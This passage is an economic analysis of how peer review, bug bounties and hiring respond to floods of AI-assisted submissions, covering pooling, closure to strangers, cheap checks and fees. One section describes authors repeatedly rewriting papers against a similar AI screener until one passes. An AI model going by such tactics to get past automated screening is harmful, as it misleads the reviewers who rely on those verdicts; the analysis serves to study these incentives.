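*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models authors choosing between exploratory research and research designed for acceptance, and reviewers choosing between careful assessment and quick proxies for quality. In each group, the more rewarding choice spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that careful reviewers accept 50% of exploratory papers and 20% of papers designed for acceptance, while quick reviewers accept 20% and 60%. Once more than about 43% of reviewers are quick, exploratory papers are accepted less often than papers designed for acceptance. As more authors write papers designed for acceptance, these add to the reviewing load, which gives more reviewers a reason to be quick.

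The game can settle with careful reviewers and exploratory authors, or with neither. The outcome depends on where each side starts and how fast it adapts. Audits and rewards for careful reviewing can make the bad outcome unstable, so that people move away from it without further intervention. A weaker or temporary measure works only if it changes enough people's behavior to push the group past the boundary between the two outcomes.

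If a quick review saves three hours and the penalty for getting caught is equivalent to 100 hours of work, a conference's audits would need to catch a little over 3% of quick reviews to deter them. ICML caught perhaps one in six of the reviewers who broke its ban, but they could not have allowed for that risk because ICML had hidden the marker that gave them away. A second year in which reviewers knew the chance of detection would be a better test of deterrence.

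### Five outcomes and what sustains them

These models point to five places where the contest could come to rest:

| Outcome | It can last if |
|---|---|
| Pooling | weak submitters can cheaply copy whatever the gatekeeper looks at, and an average submission is still worth having |
| Closure to strangers | people the gatekeeper already knows supply enough good work |
| Separation through cheap checking | a check tests the claim itself, costs little and hardly ever passes a weak submission |
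| AI screeners gamed by AI submitters | submitters can rehearse against a similar system, and nobody checks its verdicts |
| More good submissions than anyone can act on | most submissions are good, but acting on them costs much more than judging them |

An institution can be in more than one of these positions at once. Google, for example, closed part of its open-source bounty to everyone while paying more for difficult attacks on Android.

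### Pooling

Suppose the gatekeeper in the worked example can no longer tell candidates apart at all and still picks 68 winners, but at random. About seven of them will be strong. Every candidate has a 6.8% chance of winning, worth $34 on average, so a fee high enough to drive out the weak candidates would drive out the strong ones too. A flat fee can separate strong candidates from weak ones only while the gatekeeper can still tell them apart to some degree.

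A gatekeeper can stop distinguishing some submitters while still distinguishing others. In Achim's model of peer review, the editor tries to keep weak researchers from imitating strong ones by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more. Reviewers want their time to contribute to science, so they offer less of it as the average value of what they read falls. This decline can level off when the editor stops trying to distinguish some authors. In a version with two kinds of researcher, Achim finds that charging a higher fee for more ambitious papers can restore the best allocation once papers are easy enough to produce. Cetemen and Ozdenoren, whom Achim cites, show that people of different ability can remain distinguishable despite AI without such a fee, but the ablest must then do even more to stand out.

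Pooling may also reduce the value of the prize until strong candidates leave. Bichler and Gopal assume that an acceptance is worth less to an author when weak papers get accepted as well. In the worked example, 26% of the winners at a cost of $1 were weak, which would cut the prize from $500 to about $368. A strong candidate's attempt would then be worth $184 instead of $250. If the real work behind a strong submission still costs $200, strong candidates stop submitting, and an acceptance soon loses its value. Bichler and Gopal find that participation disappears suddenly once the amount of accepted junk passes a threshold, so a journal could look healthy until shortly before it fails.

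Freelancer.com has moved towards pooling without such a collapse. Even in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, where letters carry no information, employers go by price and past reviews and fill nearly as many jobs as before. Employers also care about their own hires, not other employers', so weak hires elsewhere do not reduce the value of a good one.

*Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) applies signalling theory to academic jobs. Applicants choose between deep study, which takes more effort and builds understanding, and shallow study with AI, which produces a lot of output with little effort. The result depends on how much recruiters value each. A committee that counts papers gives applicants little reason to choose deep study.

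### Closure to strangers

A gatekeeper can avoid the flood by accepting work only from people with a track record. Suppose that all 900 weak candidates and 40 of the 100 strong ones are strangers. Letting strangers in brings 940 submissions and 20 good winners. Leaving the prize aside, excluding them saves money if a good submission is worth less than the cost of reading 47 submissions. That may be true for a conference with plenty of good papers, but one missed flaw could harm a security project far more than reading 47 reports would.

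Node.js came close to a closed list when it told newcomers to earn a reputation elsewhere or send a Slack message first. Its rule works only because other projects still admit strangers. If every project copied it, newcomers would have nowhere to start. A closed list that loses 5% of its members a year shrinks by 40% in ten years, and the one-round model does not account for this decline.

It also assumes the flood comes from strangers. arXiv began requiring endorsements from most first-time authors in January 2026, yet by September its monthly submissions were nearly double those of two years earlier. Either endorsements were easy to get or established authors were submitting many of the extra papers.

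### Cheap checking that separates again

To keep weak candidates out, the gatekeeper must hold their chance of success below k/R, the cost of submitting divided by the reward. If an AI-generated submission costs $1, that limit is 0.2% for a $500 prize and 0.01% for a $10,000 prize, so the programmes with the largest prizes need the most reliable checks. If submissions rise tenfold and the gatekeeper's hours stay the same, each check must also take a tenth of the time.

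Submitters can run most automated checks themselves before sending anything. Whether this matters depends on what the check measures. Passing a reproduction test shows that a reported bug exists, whoever ran the test first, but passing a reference check shows only that a paper's references are real. The paper may still be wrong, or correct but redundant. Wang and colleagues report finding 411 effectively redundant papers among 3,465 studies of selected links in NHANES, a US health survey.

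Vulnerability reports should therefore be the easiest submissions to separate into good and bad, but HackerOne's figures do not show this happening. The share of valid reports held steady as the total rose. It would have risen if separation had worked, and fallen if cheap AI had only brought in the weak candidates of the worked example. Because it did neither, AI must have made some hackers better as well as making all of them faster.

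*Better Together* suggests that an AI job interview may separate applicants partly because it takes effort. That effort can separate them only as long as they have to answer the questions themselves.

### AI screeners that submitters can rehearse against

Suppose that an AI screener accepts 2% of weak submissions, and that an author can first test versions on a similar system. If each version has an independent 2% chance of passing, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of finding one that does. Baumann and colleagues paid 25 cents per paper rewrite. At that price, 50 rewrites would cost $12.50, for a $500 prize. An author who keeps trying can therefore have a good chance of getting past a screener that rarely accepts a weak submission on a single attempt.

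The real gain would be smaller because versions of one paper tend to fail for the same reasons, and the author's copy of the screener may give different results from the official one. Baumann and colleagues measured a gain in AI scores that would help borderline papers but not hopeless ones.

Résumé screening comes closest to this outcome, because Xu and colleagues found that language models prefer their own summaries. Once most applicants use AI, the outcome may resemble pooling, with everyone putting effort into polish that no longer helps. But none of the organizations in these cases had handed the whole decision to an AI screener. AAAI gave its AI reviewer no vote, recruiters at PSG made every job offer, and HackerOne's agents close simple reports, which people can reopen.

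AI screening can also increase reviewers' work by attracting more submissions. If it halves the reading time per submission, but faster decisions or easier acceptance triple the number of submissions, reviewers spend 50% more time reading. Bichler and Gopal likewise find that AI screening relieves reviewers only if it outpaces the extra submissions it induces.

### When weak submitters become strong

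So far, "strong" and "weak" have been fixed in the model. Suppose instead that AI makes all 900 weak candidates as good as the others. The gatekeeper then has 500 winners instead of 50, and the prize bill rises from $25,000 to $250,000. A gatekeeper who can act on only 100 of them has 400 good submissions waiting.

Remedies for a flood of weak submissions do harm when the submissions are good. A $10 fee would not deter someone with a 50% chance of winning $500, and a fee high enough to deter them would turn away good work. Cutting the prize is little better at deterring submissions, because even a $3 prize repays $1 of effort at those odds. It does save money, and Google has cut what it pays for Chrome bugs that its own tools would probably find.

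curl pays nothing for reports, but they still arrive every day. Some reporters want credit for a CVE, and others, such as Anthropic and Aisle, are companies that scan software in bulk. The entry condition can account for these reports if R includes reputation or advertising, but curl doesn't control those rewards. It can decide which reports count as vulnerabilities, share the work among more people or close for a month, and it tried all three in 2026.

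In software, this outcome might end by itself if the tools exhaust the old flaws, but the flaws people were still reporting to curl in mid-2026 were old enough to suggest that this was not yet close. In hiring, an employer with one vacancy and 1,000 equally good applicants could draw a name at random and lose nothing. The applicants would lose out, since each would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance.

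### Capacity that grows, and papers that move elsewhere

The model gives the gatekeeper a fixed number of hours. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* instead makes reviewing hours grow with the number of submissions. Each submission names one author, who owes on average about 1.6 one-hour sessions of sorting ten summaries and 0.9 two-hour full reviews, or 3.4 hours in total. At $10 an hour, this work adds $34 to the cost of submitting, which is enough to keep out the weak candidates in the worked example. However, an author who hands the reading to a chatbot avoids almost all of that cost and adds an unreliable reader to the pool, so the scheme needs the audits that *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* recommends.

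The model also has only one gatekeeper, whereas in practice a rejected paper usually goes to another journal, which needs its own reviewers. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) found that 113 of 500 economics journals charged for submissions, including 68% of the top 50 and 2% of the bottom 50. A fee at the top can therefore send authors down to journals that charge nothing. It reduces the total demand for reviewers only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to ones that ask for fewer reports. If the papers deterred by IJCAI's $100 charge went to other conferences, the charge reduced the load on IJCAI's reviewers but not on reviewers as a whole.
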